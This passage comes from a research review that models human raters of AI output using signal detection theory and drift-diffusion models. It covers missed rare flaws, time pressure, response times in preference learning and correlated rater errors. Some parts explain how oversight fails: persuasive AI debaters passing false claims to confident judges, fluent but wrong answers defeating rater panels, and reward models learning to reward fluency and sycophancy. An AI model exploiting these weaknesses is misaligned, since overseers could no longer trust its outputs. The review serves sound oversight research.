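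*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same model to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. The tester mixes unsupported statements with true ones, and counts both the errors that a candidate corrects and the true statements that the candidate wrongly changes. If only the corrections counted, a candidate who distrusted everything would get full marks. In this model, candidates who over-rely on AI demand too much evidence before objecting, given the stakes, and reflexively suspicious candidates demand too little. Such tests contain few errors, so a candidate may catch them all, which makes d′ infinite. The usual remedy is to add a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors in the test, so catching four out of four counts as 90%.

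### Whether judges know when they are right

Signal detection theory can also score a person's confidence. An informal 2025 proposal would do this for debate, a form of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. The judge would rate the truth of each claim and their confidence in that rating, so a single debate would yield many judgments as well as a verdict. The judge's d′ would measure how well they tell misleading claims from true ones.

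A second number, meta-d′, would measure how well the judge's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose a judge has a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion, and feels confident whenever the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the cut-off. The bell curves then imply that the judge will be confident about 52% of their right answers and 18% of their wrong ones. Suppose another judge has the same d′ but is confident about 41% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. The theory predicts these rates for someone with a d′ of 0.75, so this judge's meta-d′ is 0.75. Dividing that by their actual d′ gives a ratio of 0.5. Under the proposal, a ratio of about 0.8 is good and anything below 0.5 is poor.

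Meta-d′ could be useful for oversight because it would fall if a persuasive AI produced false claims that judges accepted with great confidence. But the proposal comes with no data. The calculation also treats each claim as an independent trial, although the claims in a debate depend on one another, and one debate may contain too few claims for a reliable estimate.

### Why an ideal rater misses rare flaws

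The theory's most useful prediction for raters concerns rare flaws. If 5% of outputs are flawed, a rater should start with odds of 19 to 1 that an output is sound. Evidence at the neutral point is equally likely to come from a sound or a flawed output, so it leaves the odds at 19 to 1. Each standard deviation from that point towards a flaw multiplies the odds of a flaw by e^d′, which is about 4.5 when d′ is 1.5.

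A rater who considers both kinds of error equally bad should flag an output once it is more likely than not to be flawed. The evidence must therefore be c standard deviations beyond the neutral point, where e^(d′c) = 19. Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

c = ln(0.95/0.05) / d′

At d′ = 1.5, the ideal rater's criterion is 1.96, which is very strict. The rater flags only 11% of flawed outputs and 0.3% of sound ones.

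A batch of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them flawed, shows why this is the best the rater can do. The ideal rater catches about 6 of the flawed outputs, misses 44 and wrongly flags 3 sound ones, making about 47 errors. A rater with a neutral criterion would catch 39 but wrongly flag 215, making about 226 errors. Approving the whole batch unread would produce 50 errors, so checking helps very little if a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

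If halving the rater's time lowers d′ to 1.06, as the square-root rule predicts, each standard deviation of evidence multiplies the odds by only 2.9. The best criterion then rises to 2.78, and the ideal rater catches only about 1% of the flaws.

The result changes completely if misses are more costly. The rater should then flag an output even when it is probably sound, and the formula becomes

c = (1/d′) × ln[(0.95/0.05) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

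When a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel, so the logarithm is zero and the best criterion is neutral again. The ideal rater then catches 77% of flaws with full time and 70% with half the time. The harm from hurrying therefore depends heavily on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. A developer who pays raters for overall accuracy gives both errors the same weight, which rewards raters for approving nearly everything when flaws are rare.

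The problem does not arise in comparisons, which have no criterion for rarity to move.

### What people do when targets are rare

Psychologists have tested the prediction many times in visual search, where people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

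*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of people's performance at lower and higher target rates, drawn from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 times the standard deviation between people, while sensitivity showed no consistent change. The theory predicts this pattern. The shift was also larger when the two rates were further apart. The true shift may be somewhat smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

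In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people whose labels can train AI systems. They first reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. Students who knew that 10% of the images showed cancerous cells missed 51.1% of those images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because most students leaned towards answering "healthy".

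Epping and colleagues then ran contests for 290 people on a medical labelling app. A third of the images had known answers, and labellers got feedback on those but not on the rest. In every contest, 20% of the images without feedback showed cancerous cells. Among the images with feedback, the share was 20% in some contests and 50% in others. When it was 50%, labellers missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms on the images without feedback. The mix of those images was the same in every contest, so the change in errors came from what the labellers had learned to expect.

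With 20% feedback, labellers missed 35–40% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of healthy ones. The midpoints of these ranges give a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion, c, of 0.42. The prizes weighted both errors equally, so the best criterion was ln(0.80/0.20)/1.47, or 0.94. The labellers had shifted their criterion in the right direction, but less than half as far as an ideal rater would.

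Some of the labellers gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to correct each person's probabilities, which raised misses to 58% and lowered false alarms to about 3%. They describe this as a more extreme prevalence effect. But an ideal rater with a d′ of 1.47 would miss 58% and raise false alarms on 5%, so the correction seems to have made people almost ideal for the contest, in which the best strategy missed most of the rare cases. When Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's corrected probabilities and corrected the average again, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms still around 3%.

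Misses of this kind get into trained systems. When labellers with 20% feedback answered yes or no, the combined labels of nine people missed 28% of cancerous cells, and an image classifier trained on those labels missed 24%.

Payoffs matter too, as the theory predicts. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward diminishes the low-prevalence effect. A general warning may be less useful. In Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), 131 people classified images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. People told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions. The warning may have moved their criterion away from its best position without helping them see which advice was wrong.

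### When nobody says how rare the flaws are

People can only adjust to a rate they know about. In the studies Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion shifted much more when people were told after every trial whether they were right. Many raters get no such feedback, and without it the effect can reverse. In some sorting tasks, people start to accept weaker examples of a target when it becomes rare, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change.

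*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect with material close to what raters see. In the study, 1,006 people each judged 20 political speeches, presented as text, sound, silent video or video with sound. Either 4 or 16 of the speeches were fake, and nobody knew the rate or got feedback until the end. Compared with people who saw 16 fakes, those who saw 4 caught 5.8 percentage points more of the fakes and wrongly doubted 7.2 points more of the real speeches. Overall accuracy did not reliably differ, so the criterion again seems to have moved while sensitivity stayed the same. But the criterion moved in the wrong direction. An ideal rater who had to work out the rate from the speeches alone might adjust too little, but would not become more suspicious because fakes were rare.

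In a related experiment, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude models rather than people checked drafts by other AI models in 540 separate sessions. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took 27 minutes of lookups, so it was worthwhile only if the stated error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewers checked more at higher rates, but in almost every review they checked either everything or nothing, and they switched close to the break-even point.

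The AI reviewers adjusted how much they looked, but the criterion in the simple theory only governs what a judge concludes after looking. Caruso and colleagues describe a model of visual search with one threshold for how much evidence a person needs to identify a target and another for how long they search before giving up. A rater who expects few flaws could stop reading early, and a single d′ and c would not show whether the rater overlooked the flaw or never reached it.

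### Whether the method works on words

Researchers have applied signal detection theory to verbal material as well as to tones, cells and luggage. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. One experiment varied what people learned before they started checking, and the other varied how the information appeared on screen. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors, so an error rate measured with one interface may not apply to another.

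In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) separated sensitivity from the criterion in a similar setting. They asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, so the signal was a theme rather than a flaw. Some participants saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others explored the evidence with AI help but no recommendation, and a control group worked alone.

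Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations had a lower criterion, meaning they accepted a theme on less evidence. The difference was between 0.19 and 0.34 standard deviations, depending on the design. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion. These results are good evidence that d′ and the criterion measure different things in verbal judgments. However, the individual estimates are rough because each person judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test.

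The largest body of evidence from verbal tasks comes from research on misinformation. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) review studies in which people judged true and false information. The researchers attribute participants' errors to three factors: truth sensitivity, an overall threshold for accepting information as true, and myside bias, a tendency to accept information that fits one's own views.

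The theory can treat myside bias as a criterion that depends on the content. If falsehood is the signal, a biased reader has a strict criterion for welcome claims and a lenient one for unwelcome claims. They will reject more of the unwelcome claims, both true and false, even if they can tell true from false equally well in both groups. According to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, earlier work by Gawronski's group found that people are quite good at telling true from false, and that partisan bias more often makes them doubt true claims than believe false ones. Advice to be more sceptical could then make their judgments worse.

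One criterion may therefore not be enough to model a rater. A rater could have one for answers they agree with and another for answers they don't. If many raters share the same views, their errors will not average out.

### Telling human answers from AI answers

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) offers a demanding test because it had 3,824 participants and the material changed as the AI improved. Participants read short stories about situations such as deception or misunderstanding, each followed by one answer from a person and one from a GPT model. They had to pick out either the human answer or the AI answer.

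| Who judged | AI model that wrote the answers | d′ when looking for the AI answer | d′ when looking for the human answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People's sensitivity fell sharply with the newer model. A d′ of 0.27 means they picked correctly less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5's answers could have become nearly identical to human ones, or people could have been overlooking the differences. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typos and punctuation. It identified the source with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so most of the information was still in the text and people weren't using it.

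This supports modelling a person as a noisy detector, since much of the noise was evidently in the reader. But the table also conflicts with the simplest version of the theory. Every pair had one human answer and one AI answer, so finding one also identifies the other, and a detector that compares two noisy impressions should do equally well whichever it is asked to find. People did significantly better when looking for the AI answer, and the difference was large when that answer came from GPT-5. The question seems to have changed which features people paid attention to, so a rater's d′ may depend on whether the instructions ask for the better answer or the worse one.

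### Whether the two numbers can predict anything

Signal detection theory predicts how d′ and c should change when someone changes one condition and leaves the others alone. Testing the theory requires such predictions, because d′ and c will fit almost any single pair of rates. A change in how common flaws are, or in the penalty for each error, should move c and leave d′ as it was. A change in viewing time should move d′, and c should then follow from the formula for the best criterion. Raw error rates don't separate these effects, because all of them change at once.

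The prediction that d′ stays the same has held up well, as Caruso and colleagues found no consistent effect of rarity on it in dozens of comparisons. Predictions about c are less secure. In visual search, the direction of the shift is reliable, and Caruso and colleagues expect almost any new study to find a stricter criterion for rare targets. But they expect the size of the shift to vary from almost nothing to about twice the average. When people judged speeches without being told the rates or given feedback, even the predicted direction was wrong.

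A forecaster could replace the ideal criterion with a realistic one. The labellers on the medical app moved their criterion about 44% as far as an ideal rater would have. Suppose raters of AI outputs do the same when they know that 5% of outputs are flawed, that their d′ is 1.5 with full time and that the square-root rule holds:

| How far the criterion moves | Flaws caught, full time | Flaws caught, half time | False alarms, full time | False alarms, half time |
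| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 77% | 70% | 23% | 30% |
| 44% of the ideal distance | 45% | 24% | 5% | 4% |
| The ideal distance | 11% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

On the middle row, halving the time would nearly halve the number of flaws that raters catch, while false alarms would barely change. A developer who tracked only the sound outputs that raters wrongly rejected would not notice the drop. The 44% comes from pictures of blood cells and may not carry over to text, but the rows differ so much that 2,000 outputs at each time limit, with 100 known flaws among them, would be enough to distinguish them.

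## The case for modelling a rater as gathering evidence until time runs out

The square-root rule predicts how much sensitivity a rater loses when someone else cuts the time. But many raters decide when to stop. Being paid per judgment gives them a reason to stop early, and even under a strict time limit they can answer before it expires. A theory of time pressure therefore needs a rule for when people stop, so that it can predict how long they take as well as how often they err.

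The drift-diffusion model has such a rule. Psychologists have used it for decades to explain quick choices between two options, and have adapted it to explain a pedestrian's choice to cross or wait.

### Two boundaries

Suppose a rater is comparing two answers, and the first is better. The rater keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero, rises when something favours the first answer and falls when something favours the second. On average the total rises by v each second, a rate called the drift. Random noise adds a variance of 1 to the total each second. The rater picks the first answer if the total reaches a, and the second if it reaches −a. A higher a means the rater wants more evidence before deciding.

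Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version of the model in which the drift is the difference between the values that a person places on the two options. It gives two formulas:

chance of picking the better answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. If the two answers are equally good, v is zero and the mean time is a².

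If v is 0.5, lowering the boundary from 2 to 1 cuts accuracy from 88% to 73% and the mean time from 3.05 seconds to 0.92 seconds.

| Boundary, a | Accuracy | Mean time | Accuracy if every decision took exactly that long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 s | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 s | 68% |
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 s | 81% |
| 3 | 95% | 5.43 s | 88% |

The last column uses the square-root rule. To be right 88% of the time, a rater who spent the same time on every pair would need 5.6 seconds per pair, while a rater with a boundary of 2 needs 3.05 seconds on average. The boundary saves time because the rater stops early when the evidence happens to be clear and continues when it is mixed.

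More evidence helps only if it favours the better answer. If something in the worse answer misleads the rater, the drift is negative. At v = −0.5, the careful rater picks the worse answer 88% of the time and the hurried one 73%.

The model doesn't say how high the boundary should be, but pay ought to affect it. If a platform pays a flat fee for each judgment and never checks the work, the most profitable boundary is zero. Suppose instead that a rater earns a point for each right choice, loses a point for each wrong one, and wants as many points per hour as possible. If each pair also takes t₀ seconds of fixed work, such as reading, the best boundary satisfies

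sinh(av) = v√t₀

where sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. At v = 0.5, five seconds of fixed work give a boundary of 1.92 and an accuracy of 87%. A minute of fixed work gives 4.13 and 98%, because someone who has just read for a minute loses little by thinking for a few seconds more.

For approvals, the two boundaries become "flag" and "approve". Suppose the drift is 0.5 for flawed outputs and −0.5 for sound ones. A rater with a boundary of 2 stops once they are 88% sure. If they know that only 5% of outputs are flawed, they are already 95% sure that each one is sound, and should approve every output without reading it. If 20% are flawed, the total should start at −1.39, closer to "approve". The rater then catches 47% of the flaws, rather than the 88% they would catch if the total started at zero, and wrongly flags 2% of the sound outputs rather than 12%. Starting closer to "approve" therefore has much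 the same effect as a stricter criterion for flagging in signal detection theory.

### How hurry resembles indifference

The accuracy formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2av between the two answers. A reward model that learns only from choices therefore learns the difference in value, v, multiplied by twice the boundary, a. At v = 0.5, the gap is 2 for a rater with a boundary of 2 and 1 for a rater with a boundary of 1.

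An unhurried rater who cares half as much about the difference also produces a gap of 1. With a boundary of 2 and a drift of 0.25, this rater picks the better answer 73% of the time, the same as the hurried rater with a drift of 0.5. We can't distinguish the two from their choices, however many we collect, but we can from their response times, which average 0.92 seconds for the hurried rater and 3.70 seconds for the unhurried one.

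Halving the mean time from 3.05 seconds to 1.52 requires lowering the boundary to about 1.32, which shrinks the gap by 34%. The square-root rule gave almost the same loss, just under a third. If every rater hurries equally on every pair, all the gaps shrink by the same proportion and the ranking of answers stays the same. But if raters hurry more on some kinds of prompt, the reward model will underestimate the strength of their preferences on those prompts.

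Decision times provide a second measure of preference strength. If each choice is scored +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second, the average choice is tanh(av). Dividing that average by the mean time gives v/a. Li and colleagues base their method on this ratio, which is high when someone chooses both consistently and quickly.

Time pressure moves the two measures in opposite directions. When the boundary falls from 2 to 1, the score gap from choices halves, from 2 to 1, while the ratio doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5. A developer who looks only at choices would think a hurried rater cares less, while one who divides by the time would think the rater cares more. Multiplying the two measures removes the boundary, since 2av × v/a = 2v². Half the product is 0.25 at both boundaries, and the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, the true drift.

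Li and colleagues tested a combined estimator of this kind, and it did worse than the simple ratio at finding a person's favourite option. But that task needs only a ranking, and each simulated person kept the same boundary throughout. When a developer pools judgments made under different time limits, the boundary varies, so the combined measure may work better.

### Why a deadline differs from a low boundary

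A rater in a hurry can lower the boundary from the start, whereas a deadline interrupts some decisions and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a rater with a boundary of 2 and a drift of 0.5 has to answer within two seconds. The total reaches a boundary in that time on only 41% of pairs, and those choices are 88% accurate, as before. If the rater answers the other 59% by picking the side that the total favours at the deadline, accuracy is 67% on those pairs and 76% overall. If the rater guesses instead, accuracy is 50% on those pairs and 66% overall.

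The mean decision time under this deadline is 1.69 seconds. A boundary of 1.4 without a deadline gives the same mean time and 80% accuracy, although 29% of the decisions take longer than two seconds. On these figures, a developer who wants faster work would lose less accuracy by limiting the average time per judgment than by setting a deadline for each one.

When raters approve or flag outputs, their errors also depend on what they do with the outputs they haven't decided on when time runs out. With a two-second limit, a rater who approves all of these catches 36% of flawed outputs (hits) and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones (false alarms). A rater who chooses whichever answer the evidence favours so far gets 76% hits and 24% false alarms. Sensitivity, d′, is similar, at 1.3 and 1.4, but the criterion, c, falls from 1.0 to zero. The same deadline can therefore produce mainly missed flaws or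 an even mix of misses and false alarms.

A rater who knows the deadline does better to start with a high boundary and lower it as time passes. Evidence that would arrive after the deadline is useless, so there is no point in waiting for it late in the period. Shrinking boundaries can make sense even without a deadline. According to Li and colleagues, Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that a person who balances accuracy against time spent behaves like a drift-diffusion model with boundaries that fall over time. If the evidence is still near zero after a long look, the two answers are probably about equally good, so it hardly matters which one the rater picks.

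Response times can show whether a rater always waits for the same amount of evidence or settles for less as time runs out. Quick and slow choices about the same pair are equally accurate if the evidence boundaries are fixed, but the slow ones are less accurate if there is a deadline or the boundaries shrink. The comparison has to use repeated judgments of the same pair, or of equally difficult pairs, because hard pairs take longer and would make slow choices less accurate across a mixed set even with fixed boundaries.

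### What response times add to choices

Response times are attractive for training AI systems because they take almost no effort to record and are most informative when choices reveal little. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. A customer who skips a product instantly probably likes it less than one who hesitates before skipping it.

By their formulas, a rater with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 0.5 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and using response times as well as choices reduces the number of judgments needed for a given precision by only about 15%. With a drift of 2, the rater is right 98% of the time, and a developer who ignored response times would need almost seven times as many judgments as one who used them. If a rater always picks the same answer, the developer can't tell from the choices alone whether the preference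 is strong or overwhelming.

Li and colleagues proved results of this kind for large samples, then simulated a system that has to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. They used three datasets of real choices about snacks and other food, from 42, 31 and 39 people. In all three, the system made fewer mistakes when it used response times than when it didn't. However, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's data and used it to simulate that person's answers to the system's questions, rather than testing the system on people. The simulated response times therefore followed the theory exactly. The experiment shows that the method works if the model is true of people, which is weaker evidence than a successful test on people would be.

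Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, moved closer to RLHF with a method that learns from existing comparisons and can train a neural network. Li and colleagues' system instead chooses its own questions and assumes that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of an option's features. For the weighted-sum case, Sawarni and colleagues proved that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially as the differences in value get larger, but grows much more slowly when response times are also used.

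In one of their simulations, they raised the boundary from 0.5 to 2.5. The squared error of the reward model trained only on choices rose from 13.1 to 20.2, while the error of the model also trained on response times stayed between 9.3 and 10.1. The choice-only model was thus worse at estimating how much better one answer was when raters were more careful, presumably because careful raters almost always chose the same answer. Response times helped less when the models only had to pick the better of two new options. At the highest boundary, using them reduced the value lost through wrong picks by 18%.

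Sawarni and colleagues also used Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of images that AI systems made from text prompts, but they simulated the raters. A scoring model assigned each image a value, and the drift-diffusion model turned the differences in value into choices and response times. Using these simulated times again improved the learned rewards, but the experiment didn't measure how long people take to compare images.

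#### Real raters of AI text

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested the idea on times from people who had compared AI answers. Their method sorts comparisons within a group, such as all those by one rater, from fastest to slowest, and ignores the exact times. It then trains the reward model to score the preferred answer higher in every comparison, with larger gaps for faster comparisons. They proved that training on a group with only one comparison reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so a developer can mix judgments with and without times.

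With simulated times, the method needed only 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it. The improvement was smallest when the drift-diffusion model generated the data, with accuracy on new comparisons rising from 76.3% to 77.7%. Under a simpler model of noisy times, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.8%.

Even if the drift-diffusion model is exactly right, one decision time is weak evidence of how strongly a rater prefers an answer. At a boundary of 2 and a drift of 0.5, the mean time is 3.05 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2.3 seconds. For two equally good answers, where the drift is zero, the mean is 4 seconds and the standard deviation is 3.3. Averaging many times would give a much better estimate, but most RLHF data has only one or a few judgments of each pair.

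The real data came from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, with four ratings per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues compared response times only within the same rater and between texts of similar length. Even so, the reward model that used response times performed poorly, and they concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this data.

Agreement between raters did work as a measure of preference strength on the same comparisons. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how much the four raters agreed, the reward model gained 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and reached the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using raters' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The method can evidently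 use a good signal of preference strength, so it probably failed with response times because they are a poor signal.

That failure does not rule out the drift-diffusion model. The crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge the answers on several qualities and write justifications, and the recorded time included some or all of this work. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying again with a simpler task. Until someone does, the only one of these tests known to have used real response times for AI text is evidence against the model.

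#### Raters who want different things

Two papers from May 2026 use response times to deal with disagreement between raters. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) considers anonymous raters who each make a single choice. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A with a drift of 1, and 40% prefer answer B with a drift of 2. The average drift is 0.2 in favour of B, because B's supporters have stronger preferences. Yet if every rater has a boundary of 1, they choose A in 54% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on these choices would score A higher no matter how many people took part.

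Echenique and colleagues proved that response times can correct this. Each choice gets a weight that depends on how quickly the rater made it, and the weighted average converges on the true average preference. With a boundary of 1, the weight is 0.16 for a choice made after one second, 1.0 after half a second, and 9 after a tenth of a second.

The proof assumes that all raters share the same boundary, although a developer doesn't have to know its value. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on real choices between money sooner and more money later. The method did as well as a version that was given the boundary, while the method that used only choices stayed wrong however much data was added.

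Raters under time pressure could easily break the shared-boundary assumption, since some will hurry more than others. The weights also make the method vulnerable to careless raters. A random click after a tenth of a second counts nine times as much as a decision made in half a second, and the method treats it as a strong preference. Random clicks would mostly cancel out, but clicks from a rater who always chose the left answer would not if the better answers appeared more often on one side.

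In the other paper, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study whether a reward model can adapt to a new person after seeing some of their choices, without retraining. They prove that a one-layer transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) can remain wrong about some new people even after seeing unlimited choices. They report that adding response times solves the problem, both in theory and in experiments on simulated data and real human decisions.

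The proof by Sun and colleagues mainly shows a limit of their network, though they describe it as a fundamental limit on what choices can reveal. Their transformer estimates preferences from average choices by a linear calculation, but the relation between the two is curved. Ordinary logistic regression can handle that curve, and as Li and colleagues note, it recovers the right preferences from choices alone, up to a constant multiple, given enough of them. Times probably help the simple network because the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the preference itself.

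### Reading time, personal speed and missing records

All of these methods need the time a person spent deciding, but a clock on a website records the whole visit. In the snack and food experiments, little of the response time was spent on anything other than deciding. That remainder averaged 0.75 and 0.37 seconds in the two datasets for which Li and colleagues report clear figures. But a rater may spend a minute or more reading two long answers and only a few seconds choosing between them.

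Suppose a rater with a boundary of 2 reads for 60 seconds before judging each pair. Pair X has a drift of 0.5 and pair Y a drift of 0.25, so the preference in X is twice as strong. Dividing the average choice by the whole response time gives 0.0121 for X and 0.0073 for Y. The ratio is 1.66, almost the same as the 1.65 from the average choices alone, so including the response times adds almost nothing. If Y's answers are shorter and take only 30 seconds to read, Y's figure rises to 0.0137 and its weaker preference appears stronger than X's.

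Both earlier methods can tolerate some error in non-decision time, which includes reading. In Li and colleagues' simulations, leaving non-decision time in the data made almost no difference. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that it may depend on the text in language tasks, but they proved that small errors in estimating it have a much smaller effect on the learned rewards. However, a 20-second error in reading time is large when the decision takes three seconds. It would be better to measure reading time separately, for instance by having raters press a key when they have finished reading and are ready to choose, though this would still miss any decision they reached while reading.

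Response times also depend on the rater and the task. A slow rater is not necessarily unsure, and a hard question takes longer than an easy one even when the preference is equally strong. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within similar groups. In their simulations with drift-diffusion data, raters differed in speed, and comparing everyone's times together reduced accuracy to 69.9%, well below the 76.3% achieved by the Bradley-Terry model, which ignores time. Grouping by rater raised accuracy to 77.7%. A developer who uses several time limits would also have to group by time limit, because the same rater may have a different boundary under each one.

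Grouping removes the differences between raters that Echenique and colleagues need, since their method depends on enthusiastic raters being faster than lukewarm ones. If one rater is faster than another, a developer has to decide whether the cause is a stronger preference, a lower boundary or quicker reading, and can't tell from a single timed choice by each.

Most developers couldn't use any of these methods on their existing data. Echenique and colleagues point out that the standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, although recording them would take very little effort. MultiPref does record times, but they include more than the time raters spent choosing.

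The lack of records also limits what anyone can conclude about raters under time pressure. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Milosavljevic and colleagues found in 2010 that the drift-diffusion model can account for the accuracy and timing of value-based choices under both high and low time pressure. To repeat that test on AI outputs, experimenters would need to time reading and choosing separately and collect several judgments of each pair.

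## The case that rater errors are patterned and shared, not noise

In the models so far, most rater errors are treated as noise, which a developer can reduce by paying for more time or more raters. Several groups who study human oversight of AI think the main problem is that raters share habits, blind spots and working conditions, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more raters may help little.

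The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made this problem part of its research agenda. AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists causes of systematic error in human ratings, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It mainly concerns AI models with more knowledge than their raters, such as one that writes code whose behaviour the raters can't work out by reading it. AISI asks whether developers should give confident raters more weight, pool several raters' judgments or let raters discuss an output before scoring it. It also asks whether giving raters more time to reflect would make up for collecting fewer ratings.

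A post from the same institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers how an oversight procedure could handle such errors. If a judge is reliably wrong about a question, the procedure has to avoid that question and reach the answer through other questions.

Raters share some familiar habits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that longer answers look more helpful and that raters may prefer a wrong answer because it is fluent. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) followed people through three rounds of evaluating chatbots. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written but wrong answers as credible.

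Raters can also share a habit that favours different sides on different prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) models raters who reward answers for agreeing with the user's stated view. On political questions, such raters would lean left for one user and right for another, so their ratings might look balanced when averaged over all prompts.

### Why more raters may not help

Suppose n raters read the same output and a developer averages their evidence. If the noise of any two raters has a correlation of ρ, the earlier formula for repeated looks at partly replayed noise applies, with raters in place of looks:

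joint sensitivity = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Averaging the ratings of ten people multiplies a single rater's d′ by 3.16 if their noise is independent. If the noise is correlated between raters at ρ = 0.3, averaging ten ratings multiplies d′ by only 1.64 and averaging a hundred by 1.80. No number of raters can raise the multiplier above 1.83.

Letting raters talk first may help or hurt, because discussion can correct a mistake or spread it. Under the formula, ten raters together have 2.29 times the d′ of one rater when ρ = 0.1. If discussion raised ρ to 0.3, each rater's own d′ would have to rise by 40% to make up for the loss.

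*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to 1,000 raters, divided into groups of 200 who work under the same conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the workforce provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an illustration, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

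A common lean is worse than correlated noise. Suppose that fluent writing lowers every rater's evidence of a flaw by one standard deviation. The raters have a d′ of 1.5, and they keep their criterion at 0.75, the neutral point for plainly written outputs. Evidence from a fluent but flawed output then averages 0.5, which is below the criterion. If the developer applies the same criterion to the raters' average evidence, they catch these shares of the flaws:

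| Raters | Plain flaws, independent noise | Fluent flaws, independent noise | Plain flaws, ρ = 0.3 | Fluent flaws, ρ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77% | 40% | 77% | 40% |
| 10 | 99% | 21% | 89% | 34% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 0.6% | 91% | 33% |

Adding raters makes a panel better at catching obvious flaws but worse at catching flaws hidden by fluent writing. A single rater sometimes catches a hidden flaw by chance, but averaging across raters cancels out these chance detections.

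Correlated noise goes in both directions, since the raters may all be too suspicious of one output and too trusting of the next. A reward model trained on thousands of outputs can average out such errors if they are unrelated to any feature it can learn. Errors caused by fluency won't average out, because the model can learn that feature and will reward it, and further training can exploit that. Until someone measures fluency, though, its effect on the raters will look like correlated noise, because they will seem to make the same errors for no reason.

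### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of them, they judged that the rater had no real opinion. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, which could easily be different the next time. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive.

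In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and an equivalent request in different technical language at 0.

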